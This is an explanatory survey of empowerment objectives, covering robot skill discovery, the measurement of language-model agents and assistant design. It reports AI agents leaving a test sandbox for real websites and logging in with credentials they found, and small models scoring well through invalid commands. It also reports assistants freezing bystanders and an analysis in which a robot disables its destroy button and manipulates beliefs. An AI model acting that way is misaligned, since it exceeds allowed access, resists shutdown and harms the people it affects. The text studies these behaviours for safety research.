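Skill-discovery methods differ in which part of the agent's trajectory the learned network must relate to the skill label. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, distinguishes methods that use final states, visited states and transitions. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) lists the mutual information that each method bounds.

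These choices can give different results. Suppose a robot's sensor reports only its position, and the robot has two skills, walking one lap of a circular track clockwise and walking one anticlockwise.

| Method | Scored outcome | Information from the two laps |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | Final state, given the first | 0 bits, since both laps end where they began |
| DIAYN | Each visited state on its own | 0 bits, since both laps cover the same positions |
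| DADS | Next state, given the current one | 1 bit, since the next position shows the direction |

*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduces DADS, which trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the skill label, instead of predicting the label. Belikov points out that predicting the next state is usually harder, because many states may follow the current one while few actions could have produced a given move. But a planner can use the network's predictions to work out where each skill leads.

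### Position as the only input

A discriminator network that receives a robot's full state does not specifically reward travel. Suppose the robot stands still and holds a different posture for each of 50 skills. The discriminator can identify every skill from the joint positions, so the robot scores 5.64 bits, the same as it would by walking to 50 different places. If the discriminator receives only the robot's location, the postures score zero, while the walks still score 5.64 bits.

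A robot scored on its full state can still learn to move. Eysenbach and colleagues used DIAYN to train a simulated four-legged ant on 111 state variables, and it learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible, which makes the skills differ more from one another.

In a harder navigation task, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order, and a separate controller chose which skill to use next. Eysenbach and colleagues let the discriminator see only a function of the state, such as the ant's centre of mass, which improved performance. They described this restriction as a way of adding supervision and used it in no other experiment.

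Sharma and colleagues made the same restriction in DADS and called it the "x-y prior", after the two position coordinates. They found that DIAYN needed it to learn competitive navigation skills. DADS already produced more repeatable paths than DIAYN without the restriction, and adding it made them more repeatable still. They then used position-only inputs for both methods in their quantitative tests, in which the ant had to reach points on a plane, so the sensor variables were the same ones the test measured. DADS outperformed several planning methods that had learned a general model of the ant's movements, but this success depended partly on the researchers' choice of position before training began.

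*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied DADS to a physical four-legged robot. The robot's observation had 43 numbers, but the researchers gave the predictor only the two position coordinates, to encourage locomotion. Twelve of the other numbers recorded the robot's last action. With those, the predictor could have identified a skill from its motor commands alone. The same problem arises when an agent's sensors record its actions, which gives it the same empowerment everywhere.

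*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) describes the restriction similarly. Using the position of the ant's centre of gravity as the input narrows the search for diversity, which would otherwise cover the whole state. When the researchers trained DIAYN and DADS without a task reward, neither consistently learned high-performing policies.

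### Restricting the network instead of its inputs

A designer can also leave the full state in place and restrict how the network uses it. Zheng and colleagues did this in their method, contrastive successor features (CSF). They scored pairs of consecutive states in six simulated environments. The ant and half-cheetah environments supplied lists of numbers, and the quadruped, humanoid and two robot-arm environments supplied 64 × 64 pixel images.

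In CSF, a skill z is an arrow of length one, and a learned function φ turns each state into a point in a small space, which has two dimensions for the ant. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The agent earns more when the step moves φ further in the direction of the arrow. If we add these rewards over an episode and ignore discounting, the intermediate points cancel, leaving

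total reward = (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z.

Moving back and forth earns no reward, and neither does a full lap of the circular track, although the lap's transitions carry one bit of information about its direction. So even with the same inputs, the form of the network helps determine which differences between outcomes the objective rewards.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much this form matters by counting the distinct positions the ant visited. Performance collapsed when they replaced the form with a more general network or with either of two distance-based formulas. The ant also failed to travel when they restored a term that made the reward a proper lower bound on mutual information, because that term discouraged exploration.

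Zheng and colleagues measured exploration in six environments, and CSF matched the best earlier methods in four. In five of the six, they measured exploration by counting the distinct positions visited, so they still judged the skills by position even though it was no longer the predictor's only input.

### Seeking good starting points for skills

Learning skills is different from seeking states with high empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* combines the two by training one policy to carry out skills and another to find good states to start them from. The first policy's rewards provide an estimate of empowerment at each state, and the second policy uses that estimate as its reward. In the continuous environments, the second policy runs for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill runs for 300.

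The skill predictor can have fewer inputs than the policies. In BuilderBench, a robot gripper starts far from three blocks, and the predictor receives only the blocks' positions, as nine numbers. The gripper learned to move behind the blocks and stay there, and different skills then knocked the blocks in different directions. In Crafter, the survival game, the agent observes 1,345 numbers, but the predictor receives only 12 inventory counts. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without task rewards.

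The same study compared two ants, one scored on its full state and one scored on a ball, but the researchers placed the ball differently for each. It was at the centre of the arena for the ball-scored ant and 1.5 metres past the centre for the other. Walking to the ball was therefore much the same journey as walking to the centre, so the two destinations are weak evidence of how the predictor's inputs affected behaviour. The skills that followed are better evidence, because the ball-scored ant kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions, while the other ant moved its own body to different parts of the arena.

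Restricting the outcome also helped the estimator work. The researchers tried a version that closely follows the definition of empowerment, measuring the information that a skill carries from a known starting state. It learned sensible behaviour when the outcome was the ball or the blocks, but when the outcome included all 42 variables, the predictor and the policies exploited tiny perturbations that gave high information without meaningful behaviour. The main method reduces this problem in continuous worlds by adding noise to the predictor's inputs, so that a skill is identifiable only if it changes the state by more than the noise.

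A higher score in Crafter didn't mean a better estimate of empowerment. One variant dropped the term that keeps the reward a lower bound on information. Its agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its learned values no longer bounded empowerment.

### When a whole policy counts as an action

All these methods use closed-loop policies as inputs, which can give an agent control that a fixed sequence of movements doesn't.

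Suppose a lamp's switch is wired at random, so that half the time up turns the lamp on and half the time down does. The agent sees the wiring one step after it starts and then moves the switch. An open-loop agent has to commit to up or down before it sees the wiring, so the lamp ends up on half the time whatever it chooses, and the agent's empowerment over the lamp is zero. A closed-loop agent can have one skill that turns the lamp on and another that turns it off, each of which checks the wiring first, so it has one bit of empowerment over the lamp.

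The agent's actions in this channel are "turn it on" and "turn it off", not "up" and "down". Pushing the switch up can be part of either skill, depending on the wiring. Similarly, two gaits that take an ant to the same place can belong to a single skill.

The set of skills also depends on training. A ball beside an ant doesn't raise the empowerment estimate until the ant has learned to kick it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* presents its estimate as a lower bound because better skills could reveal more control from the same state. A low value may mean that the state offers few options or that the agent hasn't learned to use them. The designer also caps the estimate by choosing a finite number of skill labels. With 50 skills, the cap is 5.64 bits.

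### Measuring a language model by its actions

A language-model agent repeatedly reads a description of its situation, writes an action such as clicking a link, and reads the text that comes back. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wanted to evaluate such agents without writing a test for every possible goal. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, they developed a way to measure how much an agent influences what happens later.

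The input to their channel is the action the model writes at one turn. The output is the observation a random number of turns later, with nearer turns more likely. Song and colleagues define the quantity over the environment's state, but they have to estimate it from text. A language model converts each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, and further networks learn two scores. One reflects how well the current observation alone predicts the later one, and the other reflects how well the current observation and the action together predict it. The difference between the scores estimates the information the action adds.

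This is effective rather than potential empowerment, so an agent that always wrote the same action in the same situation would score zero, however many options it had. Song and colleagues gave the agents many different goals to vary their behaviour.

The embedding determines which outcomes count as the same. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts distinct strings treats them as two. When Song and colleagues reworded the observations in a small grid world, the typical error from counting strings was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for their method. The method was less reliable on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where rewording lowered its average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits. The value calculated directly from the puzzle states was 0.295 bits.

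With ordinary wording, the estimates closely followed the directly calculated values in both games. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could move the boxes had the most. Asking a language model to rate empowerment from a written definition gave values 10 to 25 times too high.

### What high scores tracked

In the two games, agents with higher scores tended to reach their goals more often or sooner. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, performance fell, and so did the score, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

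They next tested four models on WebArena, a set of copies of working websites. Scores and rewards rose together on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. They did not on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures of varied behaviour correlated less strongly with reward, at 0.16 or below.

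Some high empowerment scores came from outcomes that had nothing to do with the task. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B had about the same empowerment score as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but did poorly on the tasks. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, and the varied pages it reached there counted as outcomes and raised its score.

τ-bench, a customer-service test, exposed a different problem. When agents handled airline bookings, larger models had higher empowerment scores and did better at the tasks. In the retail version, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models had the higher empowerment scores. They invented many invalid commands that produced varied error messages, so their actions carried information about the replies even though the invalid commands had no effect on the customer's order. A developer's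 interface is a candidate for a privileged choice of variables because it comes with a list of actions and replies, but those replies include error messages. Measuring empowerment over the order records instead would have given the invalid commands no credit.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem linking effective empowerment to average reward. It assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, so the result depends on what counts as a state. If each error message counts as one, the average includes rewards for producing error messages.

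### Logging in

Song and colleagues suggest using their measure to detect when an agent gains access to more than its developers intended. They removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop-administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step, but never did so without that memory.

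Typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error, but the difference was statistically significant. Most of the evidence for it came from passwords. Valid usernames also scored higher on average than invalid ones, but there were only 22 invalid attempts, and the difference could have been due to chance.

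The measure picked out the login without any reward for logging in, because a valid password opens pages that the agent can't otherwise reach. That result depends on treating what the website returns as the outcome. If the outcome had been the agent's own text, entering a wrong password would have been as distinguishable as entering the right one.

### A transcript and a database

These scorings can differ widely. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and can write any of them at each step. If the scored outcome is the model's own transcript, each token adds log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A 100-token reply then scores about 1,661 bits, and the score is the same whether the model controls a power station or has no effect outside the transcript.

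Suppose the outcome is the content of a database. If the model can't write to the database, its outputs can't change the content, so its empowerment is zero. If the model gets permission to set one field to any of 1,024 values, its empowerment becomes log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

| Scored outcome | No write permission | Permission to set one field |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of 100 tokens | 1,661 bits | 1,661 bits |
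| Database | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Transcript and database together | 1,661 bits | 1,661 bits |

The objective rewards a model for seeking permission only if the score depends on the database alone. As with the action record, adding another sensor alongside the transcript doesn't change the score, so a designer who wants to reward access has to remove the transcript from the score.

These are capacities, so they count strings of random tokens that a trained model would hardly ever write. Effective empowerment would be much lower for the transcript, because sensible text is more predictable. It would still count variation in the model's wording, even when nothing outside the transcript changed.

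Scoring the next page the model sees, as the website experiments did, gives a third result. A model that can open any of 1,024 different records but has no write permission has 10 bits of empowerment over the page on its screen and zero over the database. A high score on a website can therefore come from only being able to look things up.

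## Assistants: whose actions and whose outcomes count

An assistant's objective can measure a person's control instead of the assistant's own. Some of the simulated pendulums and flocks already acted to raise a partner's empowerment. With one person and one machine, the channel can start from the actions of either and end at what either senses, which gives four possible channels. The same formula gives the capacity of each.

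### Four channels between a person and a machine

In each row of this table, the machine chooses its behaviour to raise the capacity.

| Actions | Outcomes | What the objective rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Person's | Person's | Helping: clearing obstacles and staying out of the way |
| Machine's | Machine's | Self-protection: staying in working order, with room to move |
| Machine's | Person's | Influence: being able to determine what the person senses |
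| Person's | Machine's | Responsiveness: staying within the person's reach and reacting predictably |

Suppose a person has a remote control with four buttons, and a robot can drive to any of four rooms and sense which one it is in. The person-to-machine channel has a capacity of two bits if each button reliably sends the robot to a different room, and zero if the robot ignores the buttons. Obeying the person doesn't lower the robot's own empowerment, which is two bits in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the robot normally chooses its actions.

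A responsive robot may not do what the person wants, however, because capacity requires only that different buttons have different results. One that goes to the kitchen when the person presses "bedroom", and to the bedroom when the person presses "kitchen", still scores two bits.

Influence over the person is the most worrying of the four. A robot that holds a screen in front of someone and can show any of 1,000 pictures has about 10 bits of control over what that person sees. It has less control if the person can look away, so the objective rewards the robot for preventing that. If the objective used the person's bank balance instead of their vision, that would only change which part of the person's life the robot tries to control.

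### Replacing the three laws of robotics

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, combined three of these channels. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani liked the intent of these laws but doubted that a robot could apply rules written in ordinary language, since even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They proposed replacing the law against harm with the person's empowerment, the law of obedience with the person-to-machine channel, and the law of self-protection with the robot's own empowerment. They meant these as secondary aims for a robot that already has a main task, not as a complete ethics.

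In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past. It is low when the robot is right beside the person, because the robot is in the way. When the robot is far away, its position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so maximizing that empowerment gives the robot no reason to return. Adding the person-to-machine channel can give it one, because that channel rewards the robot for staying where the person can affect it.

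Maximizing its own empowerment can make the robot avoid people. In another simulation, a safety system switches the robot off whenever it is too close to a person, so its empowerment there is zero. Salge and Polani also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game, built by Guckelsberger and colleagues, that avoided standing where the player could shoot it. The companion's model assigned the same probability to every player action, including shooting a fatal arrow. The companion was less likely to flee when its model assumed that the player would never choose to kill it. This assumption changes the channel's probabilities but not its variables.

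The game combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the machine-to-person channel, which Salge and Polani had left out. In an example with two enemies, the player had more health, so the companion saved itself first and then removed both enemies.

A weighted sum doesn't preserve Asimov's priorities. If the person's bits count twice as much as the robot's, the robot will accept a loss of one bit for the person whenever it gains more than two bits for itself. A strict ranking would prevent this trade, but the robot's own empowerment would then matter only when two actions left the person with exactly the same score. With several channels, someone has to choose the weights as well as the variables.

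### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Most assistants try to work out what the person wants and then help with that. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes raising the person's empowerment instead. Its example is a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones.

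They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could move the blocks and could see the person but not the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and counting the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements, using 100 random goals for each starting position:

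| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% reached it, in 4.35 steps | 100%, in 2.57 steps |
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |

The step counts exclude failed trials. Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them did anything useful until the trial ended. An assistant that maximised empowerment would move the block, because clearing the cell would give the person one more place to go.

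Du and colleagues then tested real people steering a simulated lunar lander with the help of an automatic co-pilot. The co-pilot's reward was

R = R₀ + c × E,

where R₀ is the ordinary task reward, E is the estimated empowerment of the person and c is a weight that the designer chooses. Computing empowerment was too slow for live use, so they replaced it with the variance of the final states in a sample. The co-pilot learned to stabilise the lander, and people succeeded more often.

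However, scoring outcomes by variance instead of by the number that can be distinguished can reverse an assistant's preference. Two equally likely positions at −10 and +10 have a variance of 100, while 21 equally likely positions evenly spaced from −10 to +10 have a variance of about 37. An assistant using variance as a proxy would therefore choose the two positions, even though counting distinguishable outcomes gives them 1 bit and the 21 positions 4.39 bits.

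Later work still left the person's goals out of the objective but estimated empowerment differently. In 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the number of states another agent could reach. Their assistant opened doors for the other agent, but with a short horizon it also blocked the way into a tunnel that led to a large reward, because the tunnel offered few options. A longer horizon fixed this. In 2024, Myers and colleagues used learned representations to extend the approach to larger problems. Their method maximised the influence of a person's actions on future states.

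### The person the assistant isn't helping

These studies had one person to help and, at most, opponents to avoid. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. Its simulated worlds are 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes, shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere.

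To estimate a person's empowerment, the program fixes that person's first move, lets everybody move at random for the rest of three steps, and measures how much the person's final position reveals about the first move. The only scored outcome is the person's own position. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on the user's score and recorded a loss whenever the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They did the same for assistants that inferred the user's goal. Each row below covers 100 randomly generated layouts:

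| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander lost: maximising user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Bystanders lost control under both objectives. When the assistant had to push or pull boxes itself, the differences between the objectives could have been due to chance. The difference was large when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant gains less from freezing.

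The 27% may understate how often the bystander would have been better off with no assistant at all. The trained assistant is compared with one acting at random, which would sometimes freeze the bystander and so lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

The assistants did harm in several ways. One that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user.

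Protecting the bystander requires a second channel, from the bystander's actions to the bystander's outcomes. Adding the bystander's position to the user's outcomes wouldn't protect them, because the user would then score higher by being able to push the bystander around or block their way, just as the agent on the infinite grid scored higher beside a movable box.

Yang and colleagues tested a joint objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. They used 110 layouts in which each person also had to collect a key before reaching a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's success at reaching goals and increased the bystander's.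 Adding the bystander's channel requires the designer to decide whose empowerment to count and how much weight to give it, and the assistant has to know what actions every bystander can take.

### Control over things nobody wants

Even when only one person is present, more empowerment can leave that person less able to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves this with a choice between two interfaces. The one with higher empowerment gives the person seven switches that do nothing but flip, and blocks all four goals the person might have. The other freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals directly.

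The person has three steps, and the score counts every distinguishable sequence of states. At each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or none, which makes 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. With the other interface, the person can go to one of four goals at one of three times, or never go, which makes 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant maximising the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

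Counting the same two interfaces with other outcome variables shows which choices remove the problem:

| Scored outcome | Switches work, goals blocked | Goals work, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Every state along the way | 9.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Final state only | 6.00 | 2.32 |
| Which goal the person reached, if any | 0 | 2.32 |

Scoring only the final state still favours the switches, because 64 different settings are reachable. Scoring only the goals reverses the preference. This fixes the problem in the example, but only because the designer knew which four things the person might want. Whoever specifies the sensor variables now has to list the possible goals.

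The paper connects the two ways of scoring through a quantity it calls goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. For goals that can't be reached together, it proves a chain of inequalities:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment.

If the person would usually reach whichever goal they pursued, an observer could usually guess the goal from the result, so the result must carry some minimum amount of information about the goal. The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the result can't carry more information about the goal than it does about the actions. Empowerment is the most information the result could carry about the actions under any behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour, so it is at least as large as both of these amounts.

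The guarantee holds in only one direction, since the switchboard has high empowerment but zero revelation. Revelation can also be high when the person never succeeds. If an interface offers two goals, delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both, revelation is 0.9 bits. Swapping the two results, so that each choice delivers the other goal, leaves revelation at 0.9 bits, but a person who keeps choosing as before never gets the goal they want.

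Changing the outcome variables can't make the objective sensitive to this swap, for the same reason that the robot's empowerment stayed at two bits when the kitchen and bedroom were reversed. The objective also has to include which outcome matches which goal and how the person would pursue that goal. A person who learned about the swap could correct for it, so the harm depends on what the person knows.

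The paper also tested how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. It used 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, where eight actions led with varying probabilities to five outcomes, all possible goals. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. None of these environments contained useless switches or swapped results, so the measures should disagree more often where those exist.

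### Counting goals instead of states

The measure of goal attainment used there comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so being certain of two things counts for more than an even chance at four. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. The machine never guesses which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how people behave when they pursue one.

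That model lets the measure account for mistakes. Suppose an assistant offers a menu of options, each leading to a different goal, and the person is more likely to pick the right one than any other but can slip. In the model that Heitzig and Potham use, the chance of choosing correctly from *k* options is e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1), where a larger β means a more reliable person. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the scores are:

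| Options on the menu | Chance of choosing the right one | Power over goals | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |

This person does best with a menu of six options. An assistant maximising empowerment would keep adding options, because capacity is calculated as if the person never made mistakes. For the same reason, it wouldn't check whether an order was a mistake. Heitzig and Potham predict that their assistant would ask for confirmation once if the person erred 10% of the time and discounted each step of delay by 1%. They also predict that it would make binding promises when it could, because people can plan better around a predictable machine.

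For groups, Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that protects the people with the least power. A simple sum, like the joint objective in the bystander experiment, would let an assistant take away a bystander's last bit of power if the user gained slightly more than one bit. Their formula limits such trades through a parameter ξ, and choosing its value is a value judgement. With ξ = 2, no gain to three people who have one bit each can make up for reducing a fourth person's power from one bit to zero.

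An assistant built this way may also protect itself, even though its own empowerment is not part of the objective. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot with a pause button and a destroy button that it could disable. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless the person was likely to use it too often or depended too much on the robot's help. In most cases it would disable the destroy button, because losing the robot permanently would leave the person with less power. The possible goals in their analysis included destroying the robot, so counting that outcome in the objective was not enough to keep the destroy button working.

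*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists further side effects of this kind of objective, including a widening gap between the power of people and machines. The assistant might also manipulate people's beliefs. Heitzig and Potham explain that false expectations about one another could help people coordinate and so reach more of their goals. Both papers suggest penalizing any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the machine's model predicts.

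The measure also depends on how finely the list divides up goals. Suppose an assistant can either unlock the front door or provide a machine that makes ten kinds of tea. If each tea is a separate goal, the tea machine scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the door scores one bit for the choice between staying in and going out. If all ten teas count as the same goal, the tea machine scores zero and the door still scores one bit. Useless distinctions between goals can therefore raise the score, as the useless switches did. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals or level of detail could lead to wishful thinking. The goal-revelation paper adds that a robot maximising this kind of measure could game the choice of goals.

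### An AI that only wants people to have options

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued for this approach on a much larger scale. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. He reasons that an AI that increased people's power would therefore serve their long-term values without having to learn them. In his view, this matters most for a distant future in which human values may have changed in ways nobody can predict.

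In Cannell's account, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Both predict many possible futures and estimate how much power some agent has in each. The selfish AI estimates its own power, while the altruistic AI estimates other people's. Whether an AI takes power or gives it away therefore depends mostly on whose actuator and sensor variables it uses in the estimate. Cannell concedes that the two would be hard to tell apart from outside, because an altruistic AI would also start by gathering power for itself.

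One objection is that such an AI would try to keep people from ever using up their options. Suppose someone has a voucher for any one of eight meals. Before they use it, they have three bits of empowerment over what they eat, and afterwards they have zero. An assistant designed to preserve the three bits would try to stop them from ordering. Critics offered more serious cases, such as a protester who chooses to be tied to a tree. One critic cited the lunar-lander study, in which a co-pilot that gave too much weight to empowerment overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing.

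Cannell agreed that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and suggested using learned human values for the short term. Cannell also proposed matching the AI's patience to the person's, and argued that much apparent spending only converts one kind of power into another, as when spending money on a trip with friends strengthens social ties. On this view, the lander hovered because the game was too short and the weight was wrong. If the game included limited fuel and years of life after the mission, landing safely would also be the empowering choice. The hardest case was a person who wants to die. Cannell held that a well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, and a critic replied that several countries allow euthanasia.

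Part of the hoarding problem depends on whether the channel includes the assistant's own future behaviour. If the assistant values the voucher as though it will let the person use it tomorrow, but refuses again when tomorrow comes, the person never eats. If the calculation includes those refusals, a voucher the person can never use provides no options, so the assistant gains nothing by blocking it. Heitzig and Potham's measure includes the machine's behaviour, and they predict that the machine would eventually obey. It would still have a reason to delay an irreversible choice, because delay lets the person keep the power to decide for longer.

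Critics also feared that the AI would reshape people to want power for its own sake, since someone who cares only about gaining options will never use any up. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them more easily than it could change them into better earners, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity for that person's empowerment to mean anything. The critics answered that the AI would still have an incentive to change people as much as the identity requirement allowed. Cannell accepted that an AI might eventually try to change people's minds, but expected such changes to be in their long-term interest.

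An assistant scored on effective empowerment, the control that people actually exercise, still has an incentive to change them. A person who always does the sensible thing scores zero, so the assistant would have a reason to make people less predictable. The measure based on goals avoids that problem because it scores how well a person would do at each goal on a fixed list. But it still rewards making someone better at pursuing those goals, including ones the person doesn't have.

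Another critic imagined an AI that sits a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has 20 switches, each of about a million settings leads to a different future, so the person has 20 bits of empowerment. But nobody could work out which setting leads to which future, so a person who wanted a particular future would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting it.

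Cannell had noticed a related flaw in the bare formula. It counts every possible action, so it credits each of us with control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, because some sequence of keystrokes would give us that control. Cannell suggested counting only the actions that an agent could realistically work out. For an assistant, the actuator variables then depend on what the person knows and can compute, and the assistant can change both by teaching the person or keeping them ignorant.

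## What holds under every choice of variables

Some of the comparisons so far were controlled, meaning that only the variables changed, while others changed several things at once. In this table, behaviour reverses if the agent seeks something under one choice of variables and avoids, destroys or gives it up under another.

| Case | What changed | What the agent did | Reversed? | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
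| Pushable box on a grid | Sensor reports the agent's position, or the box's as well | Indifferent to the box, or drawn to it | No | Yes, by calculation |
| Neighbour on a ring of six sites | Sensor reports own position, or an adjacent neighbour | Moves away from the neighbour, or towards it | Yes | Yes, by calculation |
| Simulated ant and ball | Score covers all 42 variables, or only the ball | Walked to the middle, or to the ball | Unclear | No: the ball started in different places |
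| Pendulum | Power budget of the motor | Swung upright, or in some stronger runs stayed hanging | Yes | Mostly: the budget affects both the motor and the score |
| Block world | The agent's body | Built a staircase, cleared the blocks away, or left the ground alone | Yes | Mostly: the bodies differ in physics as well as commands |
| Crowds | Score covers the view of neighbours, or own heading | One aligned flock, or two opposing streams | Yes | No |
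| Assistant with a bystander | Score covers the user, or the user and the bystander | Disempowered the bystander, or restored some control in 52% of those layouts | Partly | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for actuators, because Salge and colleagues kept the world and the scored outcome the same for all three bodies. Only one sensor comparison, the ring, shows a controlled reversal, and it is a one-step calculation involving another agent.

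### A corridor and a workshop

In a simpler example, a single agent can enter either a corridor or a workshop. From the corridor it can reach 16 locations within its horizon, but it can't switch any of the three lamps. In the workshop it can't change location, but it can switch each lamp on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 patterns.

| What the sensor reports | Corridor | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 4 bits | 0 bits |
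| Lamps, each on or off | 0 | 3 |
| Location and lamps, each on or off | 4 | 3 |
| Location and lamps, each at one of ten brightness levels | 4 | 9.97 |

An agent that senses only its location prefers the corridor, and one that senses only the lamps prefers the workshop. An agent that senses both prefers the corridor if each lamp counts only as on or off. If the agent can set each lamp to any of ten brightness levels and the sensor reports them all, there are 1,000 lamp patterns and the agent prefers the workshop.

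If the lamps had ten levels all along and a coarser sensor reported only whether each one was lit, the last reversal comes entirely from sensor resolution. A finer location sensor could undo it. If the agent can stop at 100 distinguishable points within each of the 16 locations, the corridor has 1,600 outcomes, or 10.64 bits. Including every variable in the score therefore doesn't settle which room is better, because someone still has to decide how finely to divide each variable.

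### When one state wins under every sensor

We can work out exactly which preferences are safe from this kind of reversal. Suppose the world is deterministic, and fix the agent's actions and horizon. Let R(x) be the set of final states of the whole world, including the agent's body and memory, that the agent can bring about from state x. A sensor is any function *f* that gives each final state a reading. From x the agent can produce |*f*(R(x))| different readings, where the bars mean "the number of", so

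E(x) = log₂ |*f*(R(x))|.

State x scores at least as high as state y under every sensor exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can bring about from x everything that it can bring about from y;
- the agent can bring about only one outcome from y.

Either condition is enough for x to score at least as high as y. If R(x) contains R(y), the agent can produce from x every reading it can produce from y, so x has at least as many readings. If R(y) has only one member, y scores zero bits, which is the lowest possible score.

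To prove the converse, suppose that neither condition holds. Then R(y) has at least two members, and at least one member, w, is not in R(x). With a sensor that reads 1 if the final state is w and 0 otherwise, the agent can produce both readings from y, so it has one bit of empowerment there. From x it can produce only 0, so it has none. This sensor therefore ranks y above x, which completes the proof.

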